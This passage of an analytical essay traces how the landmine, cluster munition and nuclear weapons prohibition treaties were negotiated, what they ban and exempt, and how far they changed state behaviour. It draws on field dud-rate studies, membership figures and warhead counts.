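The first concerned Korea, where American and South Korean forces relied on mines to slow any North Korean invasion. The United States proposed exempting activities in support of a United Nations command wherever that command had concluded an armistice, which applied only to Korea. Delegates discussed the proposal at length, inside and outside the hall, before rejecting it.

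The United States also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that were packaged with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. Delegates refused this too, but they let states keep anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The United States could fairly complain that its allies' way of protecting anti-tank mines remained legal and its own did not, but a separate anti-personnel mine also kills someone who merely walks past. Delegates shared an understanding that an anti-handling device so sensitive that an innocent touch set it off would count as an anti-personnel mine.

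Delegates rejected a third request, which would have exempted mines that lay on a state's territory but belonged to another state, such as American stocks at bases in allied countries. They were more flexible about a transition period during which any state could postpone its obligations, but they dropped the idea because the United States did not think the version on offer would let it join early.

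The main reason for these refusals was that an exception for one country would have been hard to deny to others. India and Pakistan, or any state with a hostile neighbour, could have claimed that its border needed mines as much as Korea's did. Another government, which Maslen and Herby do not name, asked for permission to use mines in "exceptional circumstances" of national security, and most delegates thought this would undermine the whole treaty. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked agreement until the others gave way. In Oslo it could only persuade them or leave, and President Clinton announced that he would not sign.

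### What the treaty requires

Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, or to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer them. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things. No earlier treaty in humanitarian law had banned the development of a weapon. But a state may keep the minimum number of mines it needs to train deminers, which several delegations took to mean one or two thousand.

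The negotiators tightened some parts of Austria's first draft and relaxed others.

| Subject | First Austrian draft (1996) | Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | "designed" to be exploded by a person |
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with a possible extra year | 4 years |
| Clearing mined land | 5 years, with a possible extra 2 | 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |
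| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | 6 months' notice, with no effect until any armed conflict the state is then fighting has ended |

The longer deadlines were a concession to poor countries with many mines, which might otherwise have stayed out for fear of breaking the treaty at once. Britain asked for an exemption for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind, but did not get one. The treaty also requires parties that can afford it to help survivors rejoin social and economic life, a provision the ICBL suggested.

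The longest argument was over how to check compliance. Australia and others saw the treaty as a disarmament agreement that needed thorough verification. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC saw it as a humanitarian one, in which a clear prohibition mattered most and elaborate inspections might deter states from joining. The final treaty is closer to the second view. Parties must report on their stocks and minefields, and can send a fact-finding mission if they doubt another party's compliance, but there is no permanent inspectorate. Colombia and the ICBL had wanted the treaty to address all sides in a war, but it binds rebel groups only indirectly, by obliging governments to punish violations on territory they control.

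In December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine ban treaty in Ottawa, according to Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, after the fortieth ratification.

### Pressure, status or low cost

Rutherford, a mine survivor who helped to campaign for the ban, gives private organisations most of the credit for it. He argues that they put mines on the agenda and then led governments to see them as a humanitarian disaster rather than an ordinary weapon. The timing supports the claim about the agenda. As late as 1994 every government considered mines legal, most of the legal literature on them was written after the ICBL was founded, and Belgium passed the first complete national ban only in March 1995. But attention alone was not enough to produce a ban treaty, since the campaign was already well known when the CCW talks produced their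 weak protocol.

The political scientist Margarita Petrova looks at what governments gained from leading. By Petrova's count, four states supported a ban in August 1994 and 21 in October 1995. When Canada let it be known in April 1996 that it would call a meeting, 29 states, or 15% of all states, wanted an immediate ban. That is about half the share that Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. The number rose to 50 that October and 97 the following June. Petrova argues that the early supporters wanted to be seen as leaders, rather than to copy their peers or avoid shame, and that campaigners encouraged them by "naming and praising". In *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, Petrova adds that American opposition helped, because African and Latin American governments could show their independence and humanitarian credentials by standing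 up to a superpower.

This explains the speed well, and also why Canada's deadline worked, since governments that met it could count as early. It explains their motives less fully. Many of the developing countries that signed had mines in their own soil. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States in Vienna, said Central American countries were eager to comply and share information so that they could get outside help with clearance. Signing also brings status only if there is an audience that admires it, and the campaign had spent five years creating one.

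The end of the Cold War made this easier. Williams thinks it let people look beyond nuclear war to the weapons that had been killing civilians, and freed smaller states from superpower control of diplomacy. A Canadian official told a forum in Ottawa that the arms control agenda had been empty, so nothing distracted the negotiators. But governments failed in Geneva under the same conditions, which would have helped a campaign against another weapon just as much.

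Realists offer the simpler explanation that states gave up mines because mines were worth little to them. The list of states that did not sign supports this. The United States was defending South Korea, and India and Pakistan saw each other as threats. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, took part in the first Ottawa meeting but did not sign. Most of western Europe, by contrast, no longer faced the threat of a Soviet ground invasion. Rutherford accepts that realism can explain who signed but says it cannot explain how the question of a ban arose.

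The realist view that states gave up little by banning mines faces a further difficulty. In January 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the military experts in Geneva still unanimously defended the weapon, so their armies apparently did not think a ban would be a small sacrifice. Britain and France, both of which had produced mines, changed position within a few years, in a period that included the ICRC's study and a great deal of public pressure. Most plausibly, the military value of mines limited what the campaign could achieve. Campaigners could get governments to re-examine an old assumption and offer them credit for dropping it when mines had only marginal value, but neither was enough to persuade a government that believed it faced an invasion.

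### The cost of leaving the major powers outside

The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* notes that 166 states had joined the treaty by August 2025, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not. All six have made mines. The treaty therefore does not bind some of the armies best able to produce and lay them in quantity, and a few members have recently begun to leave. Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, points out that prominent theories of international relations give little reason to expect such a treaty to work, because they assume that the strongest states make and enforce the rules.

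The majority in Oslo gave up a chance to bring in the United States, which might have accepted a legal ban on using mines everywhere except Korea, given a long enough transition. But the treaty would then have treated mines as acceptable when a state had a good enough reason, and most states that lay mines believe they have one. A weapon is easier to stigmatize when nobody may use it. Accommodating the United States would probably not have brought in Russia or China.

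The split also left two sets of rules. States outside the treaty that had accepted the CCW's amended protocol could keep using mines within its limits, and Maslen and Herby wanted to keep the protocol as the minimum standard for them. Australia had worried during the talks that a ban without the main producers might become a "permanent partial solution".

Alliances created a more immediate problem, because NATO members that had renounced mines still planned to fight beside Americans who had not. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not break the rule against assistance by joining a United Nations operation in which another country used mines. NATO governments also disagreed about whether the United States could move its mines across their territory.

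The ICRC answered concerns about the absent states by arguing that no major humanitarian law treaty had begun with every state's support. Two great powers had voted against the ban on expanding bullets in 1899, and many states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, yet the vast majority came to observe both. These precedents are less reassuring than they sound, partly because many states joined late and partly because some members broke the rules. Italy and Iraq had both joined the gas protocol when Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

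## Redefining an acceptable weapon: cluster munitions

Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that, like mines, remain where people live and farm. Governments could have restricted them long before they banned mines. In the mid-1970s seven states led by Sweden proposed banning cluster munitions and napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to its victims and burns them. When governments adopted the CCW in 1980, one of its protocols restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons, but they did nothing about cluster munitions, which were not banned until 2008.

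### Why napalm came first

*Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) compares napalm and cluster munitions because the usual explanations for why norms emerge apply to both. Both weapons caused terrible injuries, American forces used both heavily in Vietnam, and the same diplomats discussed both at the same meetings. The weapons differed in salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. In *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to 1980, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions, and the newspapers mentioned 14 times as many protests and other campaign events against it.

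Campaigns also create attention, so the argument depends on whether the attention or the campaign came first. During the Korean War, napalm appeared in daily military communiqués for about a year before newspapers published criticism of those who used it. Almost a year after that, a report describing one burned victim in detail prompted letters and church statements against it. By the Vietnam War, readers already knew the word, and protesters could build on that. By contrast, writers called cluster munitions destructive but rarely explained how they injured people.

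Diplomats responded to the same difference between napalm and cluster munitions. The ICRC took up both weapons, but two successive UN secretaries-general took up only napalm. When a ban on cluster munitions met resistance at talks in Lugano in 1976, Sweden's group stopped pressing for it, and by 1979 only Mexico was still proposing one.

Rosert's account explains why governments felt they had to agree on a rule on napalm. It is less convincing when it rules out military value as a reason for treating cluster munitions differently. Armies used both weapons in Vietnam, but the governments that resisted may still have thought cluster munitions harder to replace. Rosert's dissertation, summarised in HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, proposed that the rules on incendiary weapons and landmines also contributed to the delay by making it easier to leave cluster munitions unregulated.

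### Lebanon and the failure in Geneva

In 2003, after American and British forces had used cluster munitions in Afghanistan and Iraq, private organisations formed the Cluster Munition Coalition. Many of its members had campaigned against landmines. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), the fullest history of the ban, describes the coalition as still short of money in early 2006 and divided over what to demand. The book is an insider's account, since Borrie worked for a UN research institute, with Norwegian funding, and took part in some of the meetings.

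In July and August 2006, Israel and the armed group Hizbullah fought a 34-day war. Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, many of them in the last three days, after the UN Security Council had called for an end to the fighting. Using Israeli press reports, the UN's mine clearance centre in Tyre estimated that four million bomblets had fallen and that about a quarter had failed to explode, which would have left a million on the ground. This was an informed guess, because Israel did not hand over its firing data until 2009. The UN had earlier put the failure rate at 40%, but even a campaigner told Canadian parliamentarians that this was hard to believe, according to openparliament.ca.

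Families came home at once because the harvest was due, and bomblets killed or injured 57 people in the first month. By September 2008, bomblets had killed or injured 215 civilians, 20 of whom died. Another 14 people had died clearing the land.

Within weeks of the ceasefire, Chris Clark, who ran the centre in Tyre, showed CCW delegates in Geneva photographs of bomblets in village streets and homes. At the end of those talks, the Holy See and five governments proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. But at the CCW's review conference that November, Britain worked out a weaker text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more meeting of experts, on how existing law applied. Because the conference decided by consensus, it could agree on nothing stronger. Borrie had told diplomats and campaigners in March that a weak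 mandate would be worse than none, since governments could then claim for years that work was under way.

Norway had prepared for this result. On the second-to-last day it announced a conference of its own. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording let Britain take part while maintaining that its own newer weapons were acceptable. Norway's foreign minister wanted Britain there because its presence made it harder to call the process hostile to NATO.

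### What a 1% failure rate leaves behind

Over the next fifteen months, governments argued mainly about which cluster munitions were acceptable. Several wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct fuze, which is meant to explode any that fail to go off on landing. Some proposed adding a maximum failure rate, such as 1%.

The model for this exemption was the M85, an Israeli design that Britain and Norway also owned. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, Norway and others bought it because its makers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1%. In April 2003 a British minister told Parliament that the maximum failure rate was 2% (Hansard, 2003). British commanders in Iraq that year assumed a rate of 0.74%.

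King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, checked these figures in Lebanon. Colin King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist and Grethe Østern a campaigner at Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not disclosed how many shells it had fired, so they worked out the number from the debris. Each shell carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a base section. They could calculate a failure rate by counting these parts and every unexploded bomblet, or dud.

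At one site, at least 19 of at most 196 bomblets had failed. At a second, 17 of 147 had failed, and at a third, where a single shell had opened normally, six of 49 had failed. The three failure rates are roughly 10% to 12%. The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, although these also scattered duds. Including them would have raised the rate at the third site to 25%.

The table applies each rate to a barrage of 100 shells (4,900 bomblets) and to the 2,098 shells Britain fired in Iraq in 2003 (102,802 bomblets).

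| Failure rate | Source of the figure | Duds from 100 shells | Duds from Britain's shells in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | British commanders' assumption | 36 | 761 |
| 1% | Makers' tests | 49 | 1,028 |
| 2% | Maximum given to Parliament | 98 | 2,056 |
| 10% | Approximate field rate in Lebanon | 490 | 10,280 |

Nobody systematically counted the duds in Iraq, but a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four per shell, or 4% to 8% of the submunitions.

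The Lebanese sample is biased, as King and colleagues acknowledge, because a site with no duds would never have appeared on the UN's list. Clearance workers who searched another site more quickly estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3%. The true average may therefore have been below 10%, but the counts are hard to reconcile with 1%. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. Norway's foreign ministry, which had an interest in the result, paid for the study. But the researchers published their counts site by site, and Norwegian and British test firings had also produced rates above 1%.

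Much of the failure comes from the fuze's design. After the shell releases the bomblet, its spin and the drag on a ribbon must together free a small slide, which moves across and arms the bomblet. Until the bomblet is armed, the impact fuze cannot work and the 15-second self-destruct delay cannot start. If the ribbon tears or the slide jams, both systems fail, and they also share one detonator. Makers usually tested on hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the tests revealed little about the self-destruct device.

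Some defenders of cluster munitions counted only "dangerous" duds, those that had armed. Norwegian People's Aid gives an example in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail but only 35 of them are armed, so a failure rate of 7% becomes a "dangerous dud rate" of 0.7%. Yet King and colleagues report tests in which rough handling armed and then detonated bomblets that had landed unarmed.

Defenders of cluster munitions also argued that every kind of ammunition leaves duds. Østern replied in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* that at a 5% failure rate, 500 ordinary bombs would leave 25 duds, while 500 cluster bombs with 202 bomblets each would leave 5,050. Even if the failure rate had really been 1%, cluster munitions would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

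The study appeared in December 2007, when governments were meeting in Vienna to discuss a draft treaty. It damaged the case for an exemption by showing that the best self-destruct bomblet available had performed badly even in good conditions, with well-kept ammunition, trained crews and mostly hard ground. It also showed that test results had been misleading, and a treaty with a 1% limit would have relied on the same kind of test.

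### What the treaty bans and exempts

More than 100 governments negotiated the final text in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. At the opening, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told them that civilians had "paid dearly for the unreliability and inaccuracy of cluster munitions" (quoted in Borrie 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). The negotiators worked from a draft that banned every cluster munition and left a space for exceptions, so any government that wanted to keep one had to justify the exception.

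The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release only smoke or flares, those that produce electronic effects and those designed purely for air defence. The most important exemption covers weapons that meet all five conditions set by the treaty. They must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and attack a single target, and have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates the submunition if that mechanism fails.

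The M85 meets none of these conditions. It weighs 292 grams, comes 49 to a shell, cannot detect a target and uses a burning fuse to time its self-destruction. The exemption does cover a German artillery shell with two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. At a 10% failure rate, 100 of these shells would leave 20 duds, compared with 490 from 100 shells carrying M85s.

The treaty exempts these weapons on the grounds that their design avoids "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". It sets no maximum failure rate, so anyone can check a weapon against the list by looking at its design. The exemption also suited Germany, France and Sweden, whose companies made such weapons. The weapons had seen little combat by 2008, so negotiators were again trusting a design, though one that would do far less damage if it performed worse than expected.

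### Britain changes sides

Britain had to change its position more than most of the governments in Dublin. It had withdrawn its older cluster munitions in 2007 but kept the M85 and a helicopter rocket with nine bomblets, and its delegation came to Dublin to keep both out of the ban. On 28 May 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown instructed the delegation to support a ban that covered them. The conference agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 30 May.

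Campaigners had worked for years to change British policy. *Out of Balance* (2005), a report by the British campaign group Landmine Action, complained that officials dismissed other people's evidence of harm as unproven while collecting none themselves. The defence ministry therefore had little field data to answer the M85 study. Retired British generals had also publicly called for a ban. E-International Relations says coordinated lobbying by the Cluster Munition Coalition played a key role in wearing down British resistance. Petrova attributes the change to "rhetorical entrapment" (ministers had publicly committed themselves to preventing unacceptable harm) and "normative enticement" (campaigners offered them credit for leading).

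Britain went on defending the M85 for almost six months after the study appeared, so evidence alone did not change its policy. But the reversal is hard for realists to dismiss, because British gunners had fired the weapon in a war only five years earlier and the government had tried to keep it until the last days of the talks. A realist could reply that the M85 was meant mainly for use against massed tanks in Europe, which Britain no longer expected to face. That would explain why Brown was able to give up the weapon, but not why Britain changed its position during the talks, since it had been just as true when the delegation left for Dublin.

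### Fighting beside the United States

The United States stayed away from Dublin, but its allies negotiated with it in mind. The landmine treaty had left each member to declare how it would fight beside an army that still used the banned weapon. This time Britain, Canada, Australia and others wanted an explicit rule. They feared that a soldier who called for air support could be prosecuted if an American pilot dropped cluster bombs in response, or that officers in a joint headquarters would be guilty of assisting in their use.

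Article 21 therefore lets members take part in military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons, or expressly request them when they alone control the choice of weapon. A British officer can call for American air support and let the Americans choose the bomb, but cannot order a cluster strike. Members must also urge non-parties to join the treaty and do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

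The coalition had opposed such a clause throughout. In February 2008 it accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft so that the United States could go on using cluster munitions. Campaigners thought the final wording undercut the ban on assistance, because a member could plan and fight military operations with an ally that used the weapon every day. US allies replied that they could not join a treaty that made it a crime to work with their most important partner.

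The governments' argument is persuasive about ordinary cooperation, which no alliance could give up. It is weaker as a defence of the wording on requests, because one country rarely has exclusive control over the choice of weapon in a joint operation. World Politics Review's *Treaty Likely to Set International Standard Against Use of Cluster Munitions* judged that the late compromises made an early change in American policy even less likely, but expected the norm to limit American use over time. The clause also does not address American cluster munitions stored on a member's territory, so governments and campaigners could continue to disagree about whether the treaty allowed such storage.

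## A ban without the weapon's owners: the nuclear prohibition treaty

The largest military powers stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but Britain and other states that had made and used the weapons joined. In the 2010s campaigners and sympathetic governments tried the same method on nuclear weapons, and none of the nine states that own them took part. The organisers had expected this, and thought a ban could weaken support for the weapon long before any owner agreed to disarm.

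### What the Red Cross saw in Hiroshima

The campaign's central argument was that nobody could help the victims of a nuclear explosion. *Remembering Hiroshima* (Bugnion, 1995) describes what relief workers faced there in August 1945. In three weeks, 792 staff and volunteers of the Japanese Red Cross treated some 31,000 patients, with few supplies and little clean water. Radiation harmed many of the helpers too. Fritz Bilfinger, an ICRC delegate who reached Hiroshima at the end of the month, telegraphed that patients who seemed to be recovering were suddenly dying as their white blood cells broke down, and that over 100,000 wounded people were still in emergency hospitals. On 8 September his superior, Marcel Junod, arrived with 12 tonnes of American medicines and dressings.

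The ICRC later made its first reaction sound firmer than it was. In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, its president, Kellenberger (2010), told diplomats that on 5 September 1945 the organisation had publicly wished for a ban. But in the circular of that date, which Bugnion quotes, the ICRC called it pointless "even to express the hope" that the powers would give up the bomb, and wondered whether they might keep it in reserve as a guarantee against war. According to Mizukawa (2024), in *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*, Bilfinger did call for prohibition that October, but in a classified report. The wider Red Cross movement asked states for a ban in 1948, and the ICRC did so in 1950.

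Kellenberger's speech, in April 2010, revived the subject. The ICRC had just analysed what it and other agencies could do after a nuclear attack, and found that some countries had limited capacity to respond but that internationally there was "little such capacity and no realistic, coordinated plan". Kellenberger also asked states never to use the weapons again, whatever they thought of the law. His request avoided the question the International Court of Justice had left open in 1996, whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The argument about relief suited the ICRC because it drew on experience of running hospitals in disasters and did not require taking sides between the nuclear powers.

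### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges all its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. In May 2010 its members unanimously expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Norway, Mexico and Austria used that phrase as the basis for three conferences.

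Norway held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. It drew 127 states, but the five recognised nuclear powers stayed away. Norway's civil society partner was the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which doctors had started in Australia in 2007 on the model of the landmine campaign. ICAN's *Together we will make this world free of nuclear weapons* (2013) describes a delegation of 50 that met government representatives and could comment after each session. Schmitt's *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* reports that most states said eliminating nuclear weapons was the only way to prevent their use. These states included India, which had nuclear weapons, and Germany and Turkey, which stored some for the United States, so agreeing evidently committed a government to very little.

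The conclusions about relief after a nuclear detonation became firmer at each meeting. In Oslo, the Norwegian foreign minister thought it "unlikely" that anyone could respond adequately (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013)). Eleven months later, in Nayarit, the Mexican chair told 146 states as a fact that nobody could respond adequately, and that nobody could build the capacity even if they tried. The chair's summary, *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), also called for a binding agreement, on the ground that states had eliminated other weapons after outlawing them.

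History supports that claim only in part. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty against them. States did destroy their declared chemical weapons after a 1993 treaty banned them, but the two largest owners, the United States and Russia, had helped to write the treaty.

The third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, drew 158 states, among them the United States for the first time. Speakers there dealt with risk as well as relief. Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) concluded that even a low probability of an explosion was unacceptable, given the consequences, and that the risks grew over time. If the chance of a nuclear explosion is *p* in any one year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

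*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A 1% annual chance adds up to about 40% over fifty years, and a 0.1% annual chance to about 5%. Nobody knows the true figure, which weakens the argument. A supporter of deterrence would also want to know how likely a major conventional war would become without nuclear weapons.

Article 36's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014) reports that forty-four states called for a prohibition in Vienna. Others preferred a step-by-step approach, starting with the test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. Since the conference could not agree, Austria (2014) pledged in its own name to help "fill the legal gap" and to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons. The gap was narrower than the phrase suggests, because the NPT already barred nearly every state without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. But no worldwide treaty prohibited the owners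 from keeping or using theirs.

### From a pledge to a UN vote

Austria invited other states to join its pledge, and 127 states had done so by 2016, according to a draft UN General Assembly resolution. The 2015 NPT conference failed to agree on a final document, mainly because of a dispute about the Middle East. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 160 states had endorsed a humanitarian statement there, and that many of them then turned to the General Assembly.

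The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block negotiations there. The campaigner Johnson (2014) had asked for such a process in *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, one "open to all and blockable by none". In December 2015 the assembly endorsed the pledge by 139 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Humanitarian pledge for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons*, 2015). It also set up a working group, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted. In August 2016 Australia, an American ally, forced a vote on the group's report. The report, which recommended negotiations in 2017, passed by 68 votes to 22.

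A core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then drafted the mandate for talks on a ban. In October 2016 the United States wrote to its NATO allies, urging them to vote against it rather than abstain, because a ban could obstruct joint nuclear planning. The General Assembly approved the talks that December by 113 votes to 35.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty in New York. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands voted against it. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and did so because Dutch campaigners had persuaded parliament to insist on it. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. Its members had pressed for a ban without the nuclear-armed states when most diplomats still considered this futile, and its director, Fihn, had argued in 2015 that governments were ready to go ahead even if the nuclear-armed states were not. But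 ICAN did not have to create the frustration behind the votes, because the governments that cast them had complained for decades about the slow pace of disarmament.

### What the treaty forbids

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, transferring and using nuclear weapons. It also bans threatening to use them, which rules out deterrence. Members may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Unlike the cluster munitions treaty, it has no clause protecting joint operations with allies that keep the weapon.

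A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining the treaty and let inspectors confirm this afterwards, or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying weapons under such a plan, with a possible extension, and gave countries that host another state's weapons 90 days to have them removed. Members must also help people harmed by nuclear use or testing, and clean up contaminated land where they can.

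### The objections of the nuclear powers

On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join the treaty. They called it incompatible with deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. Supporters reply that deterrence could fail through accident or misjudgement, and that a single failure could be irreparable.

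Neither supporters nor opponents of nuclear deterrence can prove their case. The evidence about hospitals does not settle the dispute, because supporters agree that nuclear war would be catastrophic and say that this is why the threat works. Bugnion, a senior ICRC official, accepted in 1995 that fear of mutual destruction had helped to prevent nuclear use during the Cold War. When the ICRC questioned the value of landmines, it could examine 26 wars in which armies had laid them. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and only one side had them. Campaigners therefore had much more trouble reversing the burden of proof. When they asked nuclear-armed states to show that deterrence would never fail, those states responded by asking them to show that the world would be safer without it.

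Critics also say that the treaty lacks proper verification. It leaves the inspection of dismantled warheads to an international authority that members have yet to choose, and it does not require states without nuclear weapons to accept the most intrusive inspections now available. Supporters answer that the treaty forbids members to reduce the inspections they already accept, and that states with no warheads could hardly have designed a way to verify their destruction. This reply is reasonable, since no nuclear-armed state is about to join. UNODA's *Treaty overview* describes a scientific advisory group of up to 15 members, whose tasks include disarmament. But a government considering disarmament would want a way to catch a rival that cheated, and the treaty does not yet provide one.

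The third complaint is that the ban harms the NPT by dividing its members and offering a rival forum. Supporters see the ban as a way to carry out the NPT's duty to negotiate disarmament. The evidence so far supports them. No state has left the NPT for the new treaty, and the 2015 NPT conference broke down over the Middle East and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

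A more serious difficulty is that campaigners can lobby in London or Paris but hardly in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If stigma worked only on democracies, it could disarm only one side. Campaigners can reply that an American or British government could still insist on reductions by both sides, as the freeze movement did in the 1980s.

### Members, investors and allies

The campaign reasoned that a ban would put indirect pressure on the nuclear-armed states by making the weapon illegitimate. It expected banks and pension funds to then stop financing the weapon's producers, and the governments of their allies to become reluctant to rely on it.

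Membership has grown slowly. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, just over half of the world's states, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). That total of 101 is still below the 122 states that voted for the text in 2017. The list is much what realists would have predicted. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Most parties belong to regional zones in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia or the Pacific that already excluded nuclear weapons. Two parties, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their soil, but both had got rid of them by the mid-1990s.

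Some investors did respond to the treaty. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, announced that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons producers, citing changes in society, including at the international level. Norway's state fund had excluded such companies more than a decade before, so the treaty was not the only possible reason for ABP's decision. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 260 financial institutions with substantial investments in the producers in early 2025, down from 287 a year earlier. But the value of the shares and bonds they held rose from about $477 billion to $514 billion. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the companies sell mainly to governments, which do not need a pension fund's approval. Divestment is therefore better evidence of stigma than of any effect on production.

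Allied governments were the most promising target, since many of their voters disliked nuclear weapons. Instead, most have moved away from the treaty:

- Norway hosted the Oslo conference but, after a change of government, did not attend the negotiations.
- Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided against signing in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024.
- Germany observed the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025.
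- Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign once in government. It has governed since 2022 and has not signed, although the deputy speaker of the lower house went to the 2026 conference as an observer.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 explains much of this, because governments that felt threatened wanted more protection from American nuclear weapons. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), the campaigner Kawasaki (2026) writes that politicians in Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, are debating whether to relax its long-standing ban on letting nuclear weapons in. Kawasaki links the debate to a new American nuclear cruise missile that might be deployed in East Asia.

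The United States took the treaty seriously enough to lobby against it. After its letter to NATO in 2016, it told states that had ratified the treaty in 2020 that they had made a "strategic error". This suggests that Washington feared the treaty's effect on its alliances, though the lobbying may also have helped to limit that effect.

### The arsenals and the first review

No evidence yet supports the last link in the theory, that stigma leads to disarmament. The table shows the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) estimates of warhead numbers in January of each year, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

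| State | Warheads, 2017 | Warheads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7,000 | 5,459 |
| United States | 6,800 | 5,177 |
| China | 270 | 600 |
| France | 300 | 290 |
| Britain | 215 | 225 |
| India | 120–130 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 130–140 | 170 |
| Israel | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | 10–20 | 50 |

The world total of nuclear warheads fell from about 14,900 in 2017 to 12,241 in 2025 because Russia and the United States were scrapping old warheads, as they had done since the Cold War. SIPRI's count of warheads that armed forces could use rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 9,576 to 9,614. China's arsenal more than doubled between 2017 and 2025.

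New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, and no agreement replaced it. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. The president of the UN General Assembly, quoted by allAfrica, said that the two countries' strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The president also expected the world's stockpile to grow and noted that an NPT review conference had just failed for the third time in a row.

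The ban treaty's members held their own first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urged all other states to join, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They reached consensus easily compared with the NPT's members, but none of the voting states had nuclear weapons to give up.

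The most practical result was an agreement to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, though members postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Helping victims has support well beyond the treaty. In October 2025 a UN committee voted 170 to 4 to hold a meeting on victim assistance and cleaning up test sites (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). During the review conference ICAN also welcomed a vote in the French National Assembly to expand support for survivors of French tests in Algeria and Polynesia. France has had a compensation law since 2010, so the treaty does not fully explain this support, but a nuclear-armed state can accept the demand to help victims without giving up any warheads.

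## How far the agreements changed what states do

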